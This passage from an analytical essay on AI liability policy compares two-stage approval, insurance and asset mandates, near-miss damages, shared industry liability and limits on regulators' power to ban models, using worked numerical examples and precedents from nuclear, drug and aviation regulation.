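The claim that approval is optimal depends on judging outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, as Guerreiro and colleagues do. If an overcautious regulator blocked a useful model, their analysis would count this as the right decision. They also assume that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator, and that the developer can undo a release. If the release can't be undone, as when anyone can download a model and keep a copy, a test has no value in their analysis and the regulator can only approve the model or forbid it.

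### Whether firms could accept a planned withdrawal

An order to withdraw a model after a test is a ban, but it costs a firm much less than a ban on a product it has already launched widely. The firm can also use the test results to build a safer version.

Whether a firm would accept this system depends on what the regulator would do otherwise. Suppose a full release would be worth $10 billion to a developer and the model has a 30 percent chance of passing the test. If the regulator would otherwise refuse the model, the test is worth an expected $3 billion to the developer. If the developer could otherwise release the model freely, the test costs it an expected $7 billion. A developer that thought it had a 90 percent chance of passing would put that cost at only $1 billion, so the most optimistic developers, whose models most need testing, should object least.

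Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of the testing they have in mind. More than 50 financial regulators also run "sandboxes", in which firms try out products on a small number of customers. These examples suggest that firms can accept limited releases, but Anthropic kept control over what would happen next. Developers have more to fear if the regulator can change the criteria after seeing the results, so publishing the criteria in advance would make the system easier to accept.

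Even a well-run approval system does little to change what a firm wants. It controls the firm's conduct but doesn't make the firm pay for harm, so a judgment-proof firm would still gain from lobbying for easier approval.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government could forbid a firm to develop advanced AI unless it owned enough to pay for a disaster, or it could make the firm insure against any damages it couldn't pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared these policies and found that their merits depend largely on whether insurers can observe how careful their customers are.

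His reasoning applies to the earlier example of a firm with $20 billion in assets that could do $100 billion of harm. Suppose a law makes it buy enough insurance to cover the rest at a fair price:

| | No insurance | Insurer can't observe care | Insurer can observe care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's spending on care | $70 million | $69 million | $151 million |
| Firm's total expected cost | $120 million | $324 million | $201 million |

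If the insurer can observe the firm's precautions, each one lowers the premium, so the firm spends the amount on them that is best for society. If the insurer can't observe them, the premium is the same whatever the firm does, and paying it leaves the firm with slightly less to lose in an accident. In both cases, though, insurance improves the firm's decision about whether to release a model. An uninsured firm would release a model that earned $150 million even though the release would cost society $322 million, while an insured firm would expect to lose money on that model and would not release it.

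A minimum asset requirement of $100 billion would give every firm that met it a reason to take proper care. It would also exclude all smaller firms, including some whose products would do more good than harm. Shavell therefore found that the best requirement is lower than the possible harm. Compulsory insurance does better than an asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care firms take, but may do worse if they can't.

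Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* changes Shavell's model so that care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability. It finds that excluding judgment-proof people from the activity completely can then be best. For AI, that would amount to a rule that bans small developers.

Insurers may be able to observe how careful an AI developer is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the encouraging example of American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what they find. The article also cites studies in which insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse.

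Its author, Cristian Trout, therefore wants a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophes. A specialized insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which the developers would own together. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that it owns itself, because the developer would then still bear the risk. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in this conclusion, although the company did not fund the research.

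Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) are more doubtful because of the record of cyber insurance. Attackers change their methods, so insurers struggle to predict which precautions will be worth paying for. Many policies also exclude catastrophes. Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had earlier collected cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout's proposal would address some of these problems, since a single insurer has no competitors to undercut and a mandate could forbid the exclusions. But the insurer would still have to predict a kind of disaster that has never happened.

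The amount of cover available is another limit. If the firm in the example could buy only $20 billion of insurance, roughly the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers would provide to one company, it would face $40 billion of the possible $100 billion loss. Even if its insurer observed everything, the firm would spend about $105 million on care, well short of $151 million.

An insurance mandate could also lead to unwarranted bans, because a developer would have to stop work if the only insurer refused to cover it. Insurers are most likely to refuse just after a disaster. Many stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, until the US government provided a backstop. A mandate for AI would need a similar backstop, because otherwise one firm's accident could shut down the others.

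### Damages for near misses

Courts can't collect $1 trillion from a company worth $100 billion, but they could make it pay more for smaller accidents that show a catastrophe was possible. Gabriel Weil has proposed doing this through punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the victim's loss. Courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition in these cases.

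Suppose the company's model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The company would then lose the full $100 billion it is worth, which leaves $900 million of expected harm that it would not pay for. Suppose the model also has a 5 percent chance of a near miss that does $100 million of harm. If a court added $18 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the company's expected cost would rise by 5 percent of $18 billion, or $900 million. The company would then face the full expected harm of the catastrophe without having to pay more than it was worth.

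This works only if near misses are common enough that the damages needed wouldn't bankrupt the company. In the example, they have to be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. The same precautions also have to prevent both kinds of accident. A company that could stop the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely would avoid the damages while leaving the public in danger.

Large damages for near misses would give developers a strong reason to hide them, so the policy would also need incident-reporting rules and protection for employees who revealed near misses. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they are 180 times the compensation.

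The effect on bans is hard to predict. Large damages might satisfy lawmakers who would otherwise want to ban the model, but a trial about how close the world came to a catastrophe could also increase public demand for a ban.

### Making rivals share the cost

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one leading developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as the computing power it used and its revenue from AI. Friedman models the idea on the funds through which American insurers cover the debts of an insurer that fails.

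If the company that caused the disaster were worth $100 billion and did $500 billion of harm, it would lose $100 billion, as it would today. But four equally risky rivals would each have to pay $100 billion of the rest, so they would have good reason to press the company to be careful. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on audits and set up a mutual insurer, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this.

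However, rivals competing for customers may not be able to see what the company is doing, and the company could ignore them. Computing power and revenue are also poor measures of how careful a developer is, so a developer could reduce its share by shrinking but not by testing its models more thoroughly. And some harms would be too large for even the whole industry to pay for. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

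If rivals had to pay before the responsible company had exhausted its assets, the company could pass some of the cost of its carelessness to them. Friedman thinks that making the company exhaust its assets first is probably the cleanest way to prevent this, but that it may not be the best rule for AI, because it could destroy a company that was close to a safety breakthrough. One alternative he suggests is to have rivals pay only above a fixed sum. He also notes that the scheme achieves little if courts rarely hold developers liable.

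The American nuclear industry has had a related system since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Companies were reluctant to build reactors that could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. Under the limits set in 2024, the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator pays up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. This brings the total available for compensation to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to give victims more.

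The Act guarantees money for victims but does little to make operators pay for the harm they cause. An operator with one reactor pays about 1 percent of the shared layer whether or not it caused the accident. The $16 billion cap would be worse for AI, because a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for a $100 billion disaster under ordinary liability. The cap would give that developer less reason to prevent such a disaster and less reason to want strict rules.

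Both systems might discourage lawmakers from banning a whole industry, because a ban would eliminate the profits that companies that did nothing wrong use to compensate victims. This protection has limits, since the Price-Anderson Act did not prevent the pause in licensing after the Three Mile Island accident.

### Limits on the power to ban

Lawmakers can also reduce the risk of unwarranted bans directly, for example by publishing the grounds on which an agency may block a model, as Anthropic's proposals do. Developers could then better predict the agency's decisions, and officials would find it harder to use safety powers against a company they disliked. In the earlier example, where each stricter standard brought a greater risk of a rule-triggered ban, halving those risks would move the firm's preferred standard from light to medium, which is also the best one for society.

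The chance of disaster that justifies a ban should depend on how long the ban would last. Suppose a permanent ban would cost a developer $80 billion and its users $200 billion, and the agency fears a $1 trillion disaster. The ban is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 28 percent. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a three-month suspension would cost the developer and users a total of about $7 billion. If three months were long enough to find and fix the danger, the suspension would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above about 0.7 percent. A single threshold for both would either allow permanent bans on weak evidence or prevent worthwhile short suspensions.

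This is an argument for a graduated response. Since 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has rated problems at power plants by colour and published how its response will escalate, from routine inspections to a shutdown. An AI agency could similarly begin by restricting a model's use for hacking, and suspend the whole model only if that failed.

A time limit on a ban forces officials to find better evidence or let the product return, though it can't guarantee that the ban will end. American drug law lets the government ban a new substance for two years, with a one-year extension, to avoid an imminent hazard. It did this in 2018 for drugs related to fentanyl. Congress then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. That may have been the right decision, but an AI developer would be unwise to assume a temporary ban would be short.

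A regulator can block a product immediately in an emergency and hear the firm's appeal afterwards. The US health secretary can suspend approval of a medicine immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, but must then offer the manufacturer a prompt hearing. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The same arrangement for AI would protect the public during the appeal and limit how long a mistaken block could last.

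Even when these limits work as intended, they can reduce firms' support for strict rules. A firm that expects to pay little in damages may want strict rules only because it fears a long ban after an accident. If the law kept any suspension short, the firm would want weaker rules. Lawmakers therefore have more reason to limit bans that come before an accident than bans that follow one, unless they strengthen liability at the same time.

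### When limits would prevent a justified ban

A more serious objection is that limits on emergency powers could stop an agency from acting in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the agency then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

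The agency already had the power to act after the first crash, so the law did not cause the delay. But officials who hesitate even with broad powers would probably hesitate longer if they also had to meet a demanding legal test. With AI, there might be no earlier accident to learn from, and a model that had copied itself to other computers might be impossible to withdraw.

Lawmakers could meet much of this objection by allowing a short suspension on weak evidence and requiring stronger evidence for each renewal. This would not help if a danger gave no warning, or if officials held back for fear that a court would embarrass them. Limits are useful if an agency tends to ban too readily, but if it is lenient because it depends on the industry or wants the industry's products for national defence, they would make it even slower to act.

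### How the policies compare

| Policy | Does the firm face more of the harm? | Are unwarranted bans less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability combined with a safety standard | Yes, up to what it can pay | Somewhat, where liability allows a lighter standard |
| Tax on realised harm | Yes, up to what it can pay | Little effect |
| Tax on expected harm | Yes, by the regulator's estimate | No; too high an estimate works like a ban |
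| Two-stage approval | No; it controls releases instead | Yes, if the regulator would otherwise refuse untested models |
| Minimum assets | Yes, for firms that qualify | No; it excludes smaller firms |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, up to the cover available, if insurers can observe care | No, unless the government steps in when insurers refuse |
| Damages for near misses | Yes, if near misses are common and come to light | Unclear |
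| Shared residual liability | Only through pressure from rivals | Possibly, because victims need the other firms' profits |
| Price-Anderson system | Little, and a rich firm faces less because of the cap | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Published thresholds | No | Yes, but a high threshold also prevents justified bans |
| Graduated, time-limited suspensions | No; they also weaken the fear of backlash | Yes, if renewals require stronger evidence |
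| Appeal rights | No | Yes, and a hearing after the block avoids delay |
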